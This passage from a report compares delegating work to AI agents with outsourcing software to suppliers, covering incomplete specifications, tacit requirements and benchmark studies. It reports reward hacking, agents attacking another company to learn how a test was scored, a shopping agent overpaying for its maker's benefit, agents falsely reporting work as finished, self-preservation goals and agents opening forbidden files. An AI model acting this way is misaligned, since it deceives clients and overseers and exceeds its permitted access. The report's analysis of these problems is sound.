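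The staffing practices also make it harder to separate misunderstanding from opportunism. If a supplier fills a team with recent graduates because they are cheap, and the graduates then misunderstand the client, the supplier's self-interest partly caused the misunderstanding. FRONTEND is the best evidence that missing knowledge is expensive even without high turnover, because its supplier kept the team together and the project still had high extra costs.

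The study has other limitations. Suppliers have reason to hide opportunism, so FINANCE's staff could report only what they had noticed. Dibbern and colleagues also found the suppliers' employees more guarded in interviews. The ratings of client-specific knowledge and costs came from the same interviews, so people frustrated with a project may have made both sound higher. All six projects came from one company, and the researchers compared them only with one another, not with in-house work. FINANCE's own new recruits would also have needed help with a 30-year-old system, and it is unclear how much less that help would have cost.

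The shortfall that Larsen and colleagues found in captive units also suggests that opportunism is not the whole explanation. But task complexity clearly predicted the shortfall only with outside suppliers. The survey doesn't show whether this is because complex work is easier to explain inside the same firm or because it gives outside suppliers more room for opportunism.

### Whether AI agents have interests of their own

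If AI agents have no interests of their own, clients might only have to worry about misunderstanding. Legal scholars once largely assumed that AI agents had no such interests. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites articles from around 2000 in which scholars wrote that a bot does not maximise its own utility and that computers do not embezzle.

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, partly agrees. Self-interest is the main source of trouble with human agents, but Kolt saw only limited, though growing, evidence of it in AI agents. They often fail because they lack competence. A customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies in an unfamiliar situation may simply be unable to do the job.

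The standard economic remedy for opportunism is to tie an agent's pay to the client's results. This is hard to do with AI agents because performance pay can't motivate software that doesn't care about money. Developers could try to make an AI agent care about its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that this would create the conflict of interest that the law tries to solve.

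The main objection is that training can produce goals at odds with the client's, even if nobody intends it. Developers want a model to do good work, but that is hard to measure, so they may score something easier, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a human rater likes an answer. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. Usually that means doing the work properly, but sometimes there is a shortcut, such as writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. A model that has learned to take shortcuts may keep taking them when it works for a client.

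Kolt (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that runs an online business. It might make a profit, which is easy to measure, through ethically dubious practices, which are much harder to measure. Greater ability does not necessarily help. Kolt cites research in which more capable agents often scored higher on the measure but did worse on the true objective.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. For a client, an agent that works on its score instead of the job is much like a supplier that shirks, whether or not the agent has interests in any deeper sense.

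*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents have information their users lack and goals that differ from their users', so delegating to them raises the same principal-agent problem that economists study. The paper recommends using tools from the social sciences, because custom reward signals in training have not stopped models from developing goals such as self-preservation. However, economists' tools often work by rewarding honesty, so whoever designs the incentives has to know what the agent responds to. An outside supplier probably responds to money and repeat business, but even an AI model's developer may not know what the model responds to.

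A conflict of interest can also come from the company that makes the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent that finds an item at both $425 and $450 and buys it at the higher price because the agent's maker has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for their principal's benefit. This is the familiar opportunism of a company profiting at its customer's expense, and it can happen even if the software has no goals of its own.

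Clients therefore can't assume that every failure of an AI agent is a misunderstanding. Mittal and colleagues found that users complained of agents misreporting what they had done. An agent that wrongly reports a job as finished may have misread what "finished" meant, or its training may have rewarded confident reports. To find out which, the client can rerun the job with a precise definition of "finished". If the false reports stop, the brief was probably the problem. If they continue, the cause lies elsewhere, and rewriting the brief is unlikely to help.

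### What a well-meaning agent would and would not fix

If developers managed to train an AI agent whose only aim was to serve the client, it would say when work was unfinished and disclose any weakness it knew about, as FINANCE's suppliers should have done with their staffing. It would not take shortcuts to make poor work look good. The client could then stop checking for deception, but FINANCE's experience suggests this might save less than expected, because most of the checking there seems to have been for honest mistakes.

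A well-meaning agent would still lack client-specific knowledge. On a project like FRONTEND, it might read decades of old code far faster than the supplier's staff and find rules that everyone had forgotten. But the code shows only what the old system did. Someone at the bank would still have to decide which rules to keep, explain how the new system should differ, and check the agent's work.

Good intentions would help more if they led the agent to ask questions. Kolt discusses training "humble" AI agents that are uncertain about what the user wants and are therefore more likely to ask. Human agents are sometimes legally obliged to seek clarification. An agent that asked could avoid some of the misunderstandings that FINANCE discovered so late. But each question takes up the client's time, and an agent that asks about everything defeats the purpose of delegating.

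Even a very willing agent has no reason to ask for clarification if it has misunderstood the job but is sure it understands. FRONTEND's project manager caught such misunderstandings by having the supplier's team explain the material back. A client can ask an AI agent to do the same before it starts work.

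## Incomplete specifications

A specification is incomplete if it doesn't establish what the client wants in every case that will arise. Suppose a hospital orders payroll software and specifies double pay for work on a public holiday. That instruction is ambiguous for a nurse whose shift starts at ten the night before, because the programmers could double the pay for the whole shift or only for the hours after midnight. The specification is missing information if it leaves out how to pay a doctor who works at two hospitals on the same day. It is wrong if the wage agreement sets the holiday rate at two and a half times normal pay. And it becomes outdated if the hospital signs a new wage agreement while the programmers are still at work.

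Some of these gaps are easier for the supplier to notice than others. An attentive programmer can spot the ambiguity about the night shift, and will probably ask about the doctor when the program needs the missing rule. A wrong rate looks just like a right one, so the programmer would have to read the wage agreement to find the mistake. Care at the start would not have revealed the new agreement, so the hospital needs an affordable way to change its order.

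The hospital could have written all of these rules down once it knew them, unlike the standards that clients apply but may be unable to put into words.

### Why contracts have gaps

Specifications omit some cases because nobody thinks of them. For example, a client that wrote payroll rules in early 2019 had little reason to say how it would pay staff in quarantine.

Other cases are foreseeable, but writing them all down costs too much. *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss, 2013) divides this cost into identifying what might happen, devising a response and agreeing on it. If pay depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a shift falls at night, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Suppose a clause for one rare combination would cost 200 to negotiate and would save 5,000 in one project out of a hundred. It would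 save 50 per project on average, so a sensible client leaves it out and deals with the case if it comes up. *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs* (Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Finkelstein, 2016) finds that parties choose contracts partly to save on the cost of writing them, not only to guard against opportunism.

A clause is also of little use if no court can tell whether the supplier kept it. *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* (Olken, 2008) discusses quality that a buyer can observe but a court cannot enforce. The hospital's clerks may know within an hour that the software is badly designed, but a contract that requires "good design" gives a judge little to measure. Custom software makes this worse because nobody knows how difficult a project is until work begins, so when it runs late, each side can blame the other.

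### Choosing how to pay for the gaps

If every contract has gaps, the client needs to consider what filling them later will cost. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) presents a model, inspired by the construction industry, in which a buyer decides how much to spend on a detailed design and how to pay the supplier.

A fixed price encourages the supplier to work efficiently, but each design change requires renegotiating the price. Under a cost-plus contract, which resembles time and materials, the buyer pays the supplier's costs plus a fee. This makes changes easy, but the work is less efficient.

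Suppose a job costs 100 at a fixed price and 115 on time and materials, because the work is less efficient. Under the fixed price, renegotiating each change adds 5, so the two contracts cost the same at three changes. The client should choose the fixed price for fewer than three changes and time and materials for more.

The client can also reduce the number of changes by writing a better specification. Say it expects four changes, bringing the fixed-price job to 120. If it spends 8 on a more detailed specification that prevents three of them, the total falls to 113 and the fixed price is the better choice. On a more complex job, the same 8 might prevent only one change, bringing the total to 123. The client would then do better to leave the specification loose and pay 115 under a cost-plus contract. This is roughly why Bajari and Tadelis conclude that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts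 for more complex projects. In an earlier version of the paper, Bajari and Tadelis (2000) also concluded that when a product is complex enough, making it in-house is better than buying it.

FINANCE, the German company that Dibbern and colleagues studied, did almost the opposite. It paid a fixed price for FRONTEND, whose business rules had been forgotten, and used a time-and-materials contract only for the routine work on CORPACCESS. FRONTEND's high extra costs are consistent with the model's advice, though the project would have needed a lot of help from FINANCE's staff under any contract.

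Clients may pay for gaps in a specification before they ask for a change. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2004), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, studied highway repairs and found that the cost of renegotiation was an important influence on contractors' bids. A contractor that expects an argument over changes can include that cost in its price.

### What software clients chose

Software contracts mostly fit the model's predictions. Fink and colleagues examined 270 contracts that a large European bank signed between 2000 and 2003. Only 42, or 16%, fixed both the price and the specification with no procedure for changes. Another 139 fixed the price but included a procedure for agreeing on changes and pricing them. The rest paid for time and materials on at least part of the work, sometimes with a cap on the total. Larger and longer projects tended to have less complete contracts, as one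 would expect if they are harder to specify.

Trust also affected which contract the bank chose. It gave the strictest contracts mainly to suppliers it barely knew, whose earlier contracts with the bank totaled about $406,000 on average, compared with $4.6 million for suppliers with an ordinary fixed-price contract. Size and length are crude measures of uncertainty, and the data don't show whether the contracts the bank chose worked.

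Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, studied the same problem from the suppliers' side, using data on 230 projects by 125 Indian software firms. As Olken explains their reasoning, suppliers prefer time-and-materials contracts because a fixed price makes them bear all the risk, but clients agree to time and materials only if the supplier has a reputation for controlling costs. Banerjee and Duflo found that both the original contract and the outcome of later renegotiation varied with characteristics likely to reflect a firm's reputation. Their data came from the suppliers' own executives and managers, who may not be the best judges of who caused an overrun.

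A good reputation helps fill the gaps in a contract. A supplier that wants the client's next project has a reason to settle an unforeseen case fairly, even if no clause requires it.

*Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) studied 93 projects by one leading Indian supplier, 55 at a fixed price and 38 on time and materials. Uncertainty about the requirements helped explain which contract the parties chose, and the choice affected the supplier's profit. *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* found that offshore suppliers earned more on average on time and materials. They did not necessarily overcharge, since the client pays for unexpected work on those contracts.

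Paying by the hour may also lower quality. *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* reports higher quality in fixed-price projects, based on 100 projects by an Indian supplier. It proposes that this is because suppliers put their better-trained people on the projects where they bear the most risk. A client with a vague specification who pays by the hour may therefore get more flexibility but a weaker team.

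### The Queensland Health payroll

The well-documented failure of a payroll system at Queensland Health, which runs public hospitals in the Australian state of Queensland, began with a poorly defined job. Chesterman (2013), in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*, traces the failure to a programme that the state government started in 2002 to centralise its administrative services. The government wanted uniform business rules so that all its departments could share the same software. Uniform rules are an awkward fit for hospital pay, which has to cover night shifts, overtime and on-call duty.

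The Queensland government hired IBM as its main contractor. Newman (2013), then premier, told the state parliament that the new payroll system was supposed to cost 6.194 million Australian dollars. Business News Australia's *DISSECTING A DISASTER* reports that the system went live in March 2010 and was faulty, late and over budget. Bright Law's *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* quotes a passage in which the inquiry put the delay at about two and a half years.

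Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster* gives an estimated total cost of 1.25 billion dollars. This includes years of repairing and running the system, so comparing it with IBM's original price exaggerates the overrun, though the overrun was still enormous.

According to Delimiter, an audit in June 2010 blamed a very poorly defined initial scope and poor governance throughout the project, especially by the government. The inquiry found that the government had not adequately told IBM what Queensland Health's workforce needed from the system. The specification therefore lacked important information. A programmer can't deduce from general knowledge how a particular hospital pays a nurse who covers half of a colleague's night shift.

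The missing requirements were only one of the causes. Chesterman's report also covers how the government chose IBM and managed the project, and why it switched the system on. Users found problems during acceptance testing, so the government had a chance to stop before the faults affected people's pay. iTnews reported that IBM rejected the inquiry's findings.

When the project went wrong, the government settled with IBM. Chesterman lists IBM's threat to sue and the fear of being left with an unsupported payroll system among the influences on that decision. He concluded that ending IBM's services would not have risked a catastrophic collapse. But a client that believes it can't manage without its supplier is in a poor position to argue about what the contract was supposed to include.

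### The brief as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies contract theory to AI by comparing a contract to a reward function, the formula developers use to score a system's behaviour during training. Developers can't specify the right reward for every situation, for much the same reasons that clients can't write a clause for every case.

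Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot may knock it over, because the reward function does not cover vases. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it, because the worker understands that the job has implied terms, which come from law, custom and shared norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers work out how to build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

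The comparison applies to an AI agent's brief at least as well as to a reward function. A three-sentence brief is far less complete than any contract in the bank's archive, so the agent has to supply most of the terms.

But the argument is conceptual, and it predates today's AI agents. Their language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing and probably don't need to be told about the vase. Knowing general norms helps less with one organisation's own rules, such as which customer files a contractor may open. Human workers also could lose their job or end up in court if they ignore implied terms. An agent may know what people normally expect and still not act on it.

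### What AI agents do with an incomplete brief

The most detailed evidence on how agents handle these gaps is from October 2026. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, took 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of the brief for each. One version was complete. The others had a gap in one of three areas:

- the goal, meaning what the agent should produce
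- the context, such as which data to use
- the constraints, meaning what the agent may and may not do

In each area, the information was ambiguous in one version of the brief and missing from another. In one task, for example, the complete brief specified a precise count of the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the instruction was to produce a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal named the file but not the output required.

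Huang and colleagues ran every version three times with each of 20 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. The five models were two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. The researchers scored separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints in the complete brief. A run counted as a success only if the agent did both.

| Brief | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
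|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Unclear goals reduced completion by 57 percentage points on average, compared with the complete brief. Unclear context reduced it by 51 points. Agents also used the most computing when context was unclear, about 67,000 more tokens (the units of text that models process) per run, possibly because they were searching through and comparing data sources. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2 points but compliance by 73.

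Some of the unfinished runs were not really failures. It is sensible for an agent to stop and ask what the client wants, but nobody answered the questions in this experiment, so those tasks mostly stayed unfinished. Each run also had a five-minute limit.

The 73-point drop in compliance shows that these agents rarely guessed the client's restrictions for themselves. Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents access to forbidden tools and, in the version with missing constraints, did not tell them what was forbidden, so breaking a rule in that version was not disobedience. Ordinary work also contains fewer such traps, so the drop is not an estimate of how often agents break rules in practice.

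Of the five models tested, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete briefs but the lowest average success rates with incomplete ones. A client that chooses an agent by its score on carefully written test tasks may therefore pick the wrong one for its own hastily written requests. Newer models have since overtaken all five and may handle gaps better.

### Finished work that breaks a rule

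A broken constraint is often worse for the client than an unfinished task. If an agent stops because it doesn't know what to produce, the client loses some time but knows something is wrong. The client can then add the missing information and start again. If the agent finishes the task by breaking a constraint, the client may accept and use the result without knowing this.

The results in the table suggest how often this could happen. More than three in four finished runs broke a constraint when the constraints were unclear, compared with about one in twenty when the goal was unclear.

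A client who inspects only the finished work might not see the problem. In the directory permissions task, an agent could set every permission correctly and still fail because it had opened a forbidden credentials file along the way. Huang and colleagues caught this by checking a log of the agent's actions.

Finished work can also break a rule in a way that is visible but easy to overlook. Suppose a marketing manager asks an agent to email customers about a sale but forgets to tell it to exclude those who have opted out. The email is well written and goes to the right address for everyone on the list. The manager learns of the mistake when complaints arrive, too late to recall the emails.

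### What clarifying questions recover

An agent could avoid many of these failures by asking questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (February 2026) tested how much this helps, using models that are now about a year old. They deleted details from the briefs of tasks that agents could otherwise do, and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. This user was another language model, which knew the deleted details and answered only questions about them. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

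Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 tasks involving software tools when it had the full brief, but 47% when details were missing. When it could ask questions, it solved 78%, recovering 31 of the 53 percentage points it had lost.

The benefit depended heavily on whether the agent asked questions. In a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and solved no more tasks than before, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

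An agent can ask many questions that add little. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions but gained the least per question in two of the three sets of tasks. When Pu and colleagues described the user to Sonnet 4.5 as a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 questions. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124, and its average score still improved about two thirds as much.

A question is also useless if the client can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that removing information from reports of software faults reduced an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They point out that a typical user can say what an error message contains but not what state the program's cache manager was in. They trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions. Its questions helped the agent solve as many problems as GPT-5's did, and it asked an average of 3.0 per problem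 instead of 5.1.

Another approach trains the agent to ask a question only if the answer would improve its decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller has to arrive would help the agent choose, but asking which airline the traveller prefers would not, even though the answer would reveal something about the traveller. During training, the researchers ran the same task from the same point with and without a given question, and used the difference in results as the question's value. In October 2026, a small model trained this way had the highest average score in all ten of their test settings.

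These studies probably overstate how well asking questions would work in an office, because a simulated user replies at once and has the complete brief to consult. A real client may be in a meeting or may never have thought about the case.

### Rules that the agent does not suspect

Asking questions helps agents least with the gaps in a brief that are hardest to notice. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened in *AM-BENCH* if somebody had answered the agents' questions. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete brief. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the answer would supply everything missing. Answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

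An agent without a goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but an agent that doesn't know a file is off limits opens it, finds what it needs and carries on. Nothing in the work prompts it to ask, just as FINANCE's suppliers had no reason to ask about a requirement they thought they understood.

Ambiguous wording can hide a gap in the same way. Pu and colleagues found that agents given a vague phrase such as "the file" often made confident but incorrect assumptions, whereas deleting the detail entirely could make the gap obvious. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues estimated that clarifying the goal would have added 24 points when it was missing but fewer than 7 when it was ambiguous.

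A request that is missing a detail can still make sense as a different request. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34, which becomes a request for all users if the age limits are left out. An agent can fulfil that request exactly and still deliver the wrong list. They removed such cases because they wanted tasks that were clearly incomplete. That was reasonable for their purpose, but their results leave out some of the cases in which an agent is least likely to ask for clarification.

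The harness, the software around the model, also affects how often an agent asks for clarification. *AM-BENCH* ran the same five models in four harnesses. When briefs were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. A client that wants more questions may therefore get them by changing the harness, without waiting for a better model.

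A client who has the agent explain the job back before starting can also ask it to list its assumptions and the files and tools it plans to use. The list may remind the client of a rule the agent doesn't know about. The marketing manager may forget to mention customers who have opted out, but would probably notice the problem on reading "I will email everyone on the list". This works only if the list is short enough to read and includes the assumption that matters.

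### Detailed specification or quick iteration

A client of an AI agent can write a long specification in advance, or write a short one and correct the drafts that come back. In Bajari and Tadelis's model, an incomplete specification is expensive under a fixed price because each change requires a new negotiation. An AI agent doesn't negotiate over changes and can redo the work cheaply, which favours the short specification. The client still has to review each draft and work out what to change.

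If each review takes 15 minutes, a specification that takes two hours to write has to prevent eight rounds of correction to make up for the time. For a single web page that would need only three rounds, the client should write a few lines and start. If the same specification will cover 50 similar pages, it is worth the two hours.

An essay published by O'Reilly makes a similar argument about total cost, though without data. It recommends detailed specifications for predictable work that is easy to test, such as transferring data between systems, and looser ones for exploratory work. It also recommends more detail when several agents pass work to one another, because one agent may build on another's misunderstanding long before a person sees the result.

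The O'Reilly essay warns that a careful, detailed specification can still contradict itself or precisely describe the wrong thing. An agent that follows it will produce work that looks coherent and may pass the client's tests. The essay suggests having one agent draft a short specification with its assumptions and open questions, and a second agent look for contradictions and missing cases. This may catch ambiguities, but neither agent can recognise a wrong pay rate without access to the wage agreement.

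Long specifications also go out of date. If old plans and abandoned requirements stay in the files an agent reads, it may try to follow both the old instructions and the new ones. Someone has to delete the old material whenever the plan changes, so a long specification takes work to maintain as well as to write.

A more serious limitation of quick iteration is that it corrects only what the client can see in a draft. The client will notice if a refund page has the wrong layout, but not if the agent copied real customers' records to test the page. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state which actions and data access they permit before describing the result they want. The client can leave the layout to later drafts, but should put the rule about customer records in the first brief, because the agent may break it before it produces a draft.

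## Tacit requirements

A tacit requirement is a standard the client applies to the work but has not stated, and may be unable to state. A hospital would struggle to write down what makes a payroll screen easy for a tired clerk to use, even though its clerks might quickly agree on which of two screens was better.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1966) summed up tacit knowledge in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins (2010) later distinguished kinds of tacit knowledge by where they come from. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, comes from dealing with the physical world and is held in the body. Collective tacit knowledge, such as how blunt an email to a particular customer can be, comes from taking part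 in a group whose norms change too often for anyone to put them into words.

Most of the tacit knowledge in office work is probably collective, and written rules can be a poor substitute for it. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

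### Why a requirement goes unstated

Some requirements are missing from a brief because nobody bothered to mention them. A Canadian software company may expect every error message in both English and French. An assistant may expect reports as PDFs because the director reads them on a phone. Either would state the requirement at once if asked, so a longer brief solves the problem.

Other requirements are missing because the client's staff don't know they have them. Suppose a warehouse's old program lists late orders first, and the staff always start at the top of the list. They discover that they relied on this only when a new program lists orders alphabetically and the late ones go out even later. Similarly, a secretary may always keep two rival directors' presentations apart without thinking of it as a rule, until a temp schedules them back to back. A longer brief doesn't help because nobody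 knows what to add, but a trial run or a draft might expose the requirement so somebody can write it down.

People can also apply some standards that they can't describe well enough for anyone else to apply. An experienced programmer may reject a change as "too clever for this project", but that phrase would not help a newcomer judge the next ten changes. A manager can tell that a letter to a bereaved customer sounds cold, but telling the next writer to "be warm, but not too warm" would not help much. A longer brief adds little information about such standards, and a newcomer is more likely to learn them from examples, practice and correction.

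A client often can't tell in advance which of these problems it has. For example, it may believe its taste in letters can't be put into words when nobody has seriously tried.

### Common ground and three ways to coordinate

Colleagues can give each other short instructions because they have common ground, which *Integrating distributed work* (Srikanth and Puranam, 2011) defines as "knowledge that is shared and known to be shared". Suppose an accountant knows that nobody should update the billing system on the last day of the month. If she wrongly assumes that a new programmer knows this too, she says nothing and he installs an update that day. If he does know but she is unsure, she still has to spend time reminding him.

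Srikanth and Puranam (2014), in *The Firm as a Coordination System*, describe three general ways in which people whose work depends on one another can fit it together:

- **Ongoing communication:** people keep talking, which updates their common ground as the work changes. It works best face to face.
- **Modularity:** somebody divides the work into parts and specifies how the parts connect. Each team then needs to know little about the others beyond those connections.
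- **Tacit coordination:** people rely on knowledge they already share, or watch one another's work, and so can anticipate what the others will do without discussing it.

People coordinate tacitly when they can work together without needing to keep talking. For example, two programmers who have always named their files by the same rules can find each other's work without asking. This does not require tacit knowledge, which people can't pass on just by talking. The naming rules may be in a handbook that both programmers have read.

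### How offshore teams coordinated

In their 2011 study, Srikanth and Puranam surveyed firms about 126 business processes they had moved offshore. Processes could perform worse when they depended heavily on work that stayed in the home country. Investing in communication, modularity or common ground reduced the harm. Building common ground had a separate effect from the other two, and the results suggest that firms may have invested too little in it.

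In their 2014 study of how this happens inside projects, Srikanth and Puranam interviewed 32 project managers at two large software suppliers, one American and one Indian, about 60 projects. They compared single-site projects with multi-site ones, and projects staffed by one firm with projects that mixed staff from different firms. For each project, they recorded which coordination methods the team relied on significantly.

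| Staff and sites | Projects | Modularity | Face-to-face talk | Tacit coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, one site | 8 | 0% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Several firms, one site | 10 | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| One firm, several sites | 22 | 14% | 18% | 82% |
| Several firms, several sites | 20 | 35% | 95% | 5% |

Teams that shared a site could talk face to face and show one another things, whether or not they worked for the same firm. In one project, the supplier needed to convince the client that a fault lay in another company's software. The client's designers sat at the next desk, so the team wrote a small example and showed them that it failed. The manager thought that emails from India might have been misinterpreted.

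Multi-site projects within a single firm mostly relied on shared procedures and on tools that made everyone's changes visible. Projects that involved more than one firm almost never did. The one exception was a project where most of the client's staff had previously worked for the supplier, so they already knew its procedures.

The other 19 mixed projects put people from both firms in the same place. A client in New York, for example, talked face to face with the supplier's staff there, who then coordinated with their colleagues in India using the supplier's procedures and tools. The client seldom dealt directly with the programmers in India.

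This arrangement was normal in the industry. Citing earlier sources, Srikanth and Puranam report that suppliers typically kept 20 to 30% of a project's team in the client's country, and that projects with none there were exceedingly rare. Lower wages were the main reason for offshoring, and a supplier that keeps a quarter of its team onsite gives up roughly a quarter of the possible saving on wages. Suppliers would be unlikely to do this for years if written requirements and phone calls worked as well.

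The onsite staff may also have served other purposes, such as winning more business from the client. The 60 projects are not a representative sample, and senior managers at the two suppliers chose whom the researchers met. But the interviews give plausible reasons why firms could not simply share procedures. On one project, creating a joint method and training people in it took four months and caused "a lot of heartburn" among employees used to their own ways.

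Within a firm, a manager can impose a common procedure. American and Brazilian teams at one company kept misunderstanding each other on a project until a new manager brought some of the Brazilians to the United States to agree on a process, and then made sure the Americans followed it. A common procedure can work even if it isn't the best one, as long as everybody uses it and knows that the others do too.

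*Cocreating Understanding and Value in Distributed Work* (Vlaar, van Fenema and Tiwari, 2008) examines how the onsite and offshore members of supplier teams came to understand the work. It describes how people give, make, demand and break sense. For example, an analyst at the client's office gives sense by explaining a requirement, and a programmer abroad demands it by asking what a phrase means. Breaking sense means showing someone that their understanding of the work is wrong, which the client often had to do on FINANCE's projects.

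### When dividing the work fails

Modularity could in principle avoid much of this effort, because people working on a part with a clear boundary need not understand the client's whole business. Managers in all 60 projects tried to divide the work, but this was typically not enough to coordinate it. Requirements changed, and the parts depended on one another in ways nobody had expected.

*Efficacy of R&D Work in Offshore Captive Centers* (Mani, Srikanth and Bharadwaj, 2014) tested when modularity works, using a survey of 132 research and development centres in India owned by foreign multinationals. Because the multinationals owned the centres, conflicts of interest between client and supplier were less likely to explain the results. The paper classified work as routine if it brought few surprises, analysable if there were known procedures for solving the problems that did arise, and familiar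 if it drew on skills the centre already had.

Dividing work into modules was largely ineffective when the work was less routine, less analysable or less familiar to the centre, but sharing information between sites was effective when the work was unfamiliar.

Whoever divides work between teams has to know in advance what information the teams will need to exchange. A firm that has processed invoices for 20 years can probably say what the team that enters the data must pass to the team that approves payment. A firm designing a new kind of medical sensor may not know that the shape of the casing affects the software until somebody builds a prototype. If the casing and software teams each work only to their own specification, neither has a reason to discuss the casing's shape with the other.

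A client of AI agents faces the same problem if it follows Tomašev and colleagues' advice to divide a task until each piece can be verified with an available check. This should work well for moving data between two known systems. But in a new marketing campaign, every piece could pass its check and the pieces could still fail to form a coherent campaign.

### What written criteria miss

Developers often train AI models using rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, and evaluators use rubrics to grade the models' work. Spangher and colleagues measured how much such criteria leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of real decisions people had made about them, such as whether a software project accepted a proposed change, a conference accepted a paper or readers voted for a story. The data covered 42 prediction tasks in seven fields.

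For each task they compared three ways of predicting the decision:

1. Programs that check the text automatically, for instance by running a software project's tests.
2. Programs combined with written criteria that a language model applies, such as whether a proposed change has a single purpose.
3. A language model trained directly on the texts and the past decisions, which could also see the scores on the criteria.

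They scored each predictor by how often it would rank a randomly chosen accepted text above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5. The gap is the share of the trained model's advantage over guessing that the programs and written criteria fail to capture:

gap = (trained model's score − criteria's score) ÷ (trained model's score − 0.5)

If the trained model scores 0.80 and the criteria score 0.74, the gap is 0.06 ÷ (0.80 − 0.50), or 20%. The gap ranged from 8% to 28% across software engineering tasks and was largest in peer review and creative writing, at 34% to 39%.

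A large gap might only mean that the researchers had overlooked some good criteria. To test this, they had several algorithms propose criteria over repeated rounds and estimated the value of those still undiscovered. If the last round raised the score by 0.01 and 20% of its proposals were new, the estimate is 0.01 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.0025, so undiscovered criteria would add very little unless one was rare and unusually valuable. Better wording and stronger judges did not close the gaps either. The researchers also tried to remove irrelevant clues that the trained model might have exploited, such as the time of day a text was posted.

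Spangher and colleagues claim to have ruled out many other explanations for the gap, but they do not claim that it is tacit knowledge. The gap is also a share of what their trained model could predict, not of everything the people cared about. A maintainer who rejects a change because it clashes with next year's plans is using information that may not appear in the text.

It is worth software clients writing down their criteria, because written criteria captured most of what the trained model could predict. Criteria also captured about 85% of the predictable part of readers' votes on jokes, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

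But a client that selects work only by its written criteria may lose some of what it wants. When Spangher and colleagues ranked the same pool of texts with both methods, the trained model's top text was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top text was at only about the 60th percentile of the trained model's. Work that satisfied the trained model's fuller standard tended to meet the written criteria too, but the reverse was less true. Much of the pool was AI-generated and had no human verdicts, so this comparison shows how the two methods differ, not which one people would have preferred.

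### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows how the same problem affects software delivered by AI agents. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a code change, called a patch, which counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. In an actual project, a maintainer would also have to accept the patch.

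METR asked four active maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches written by AI models and 47 written by human programmers, without telling them which were which. The projects had accepted all 47 human patches years earlier, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The results were very similar when METR instead counted every patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptance, so pickiness over final details doesn't seem to explain the difference.

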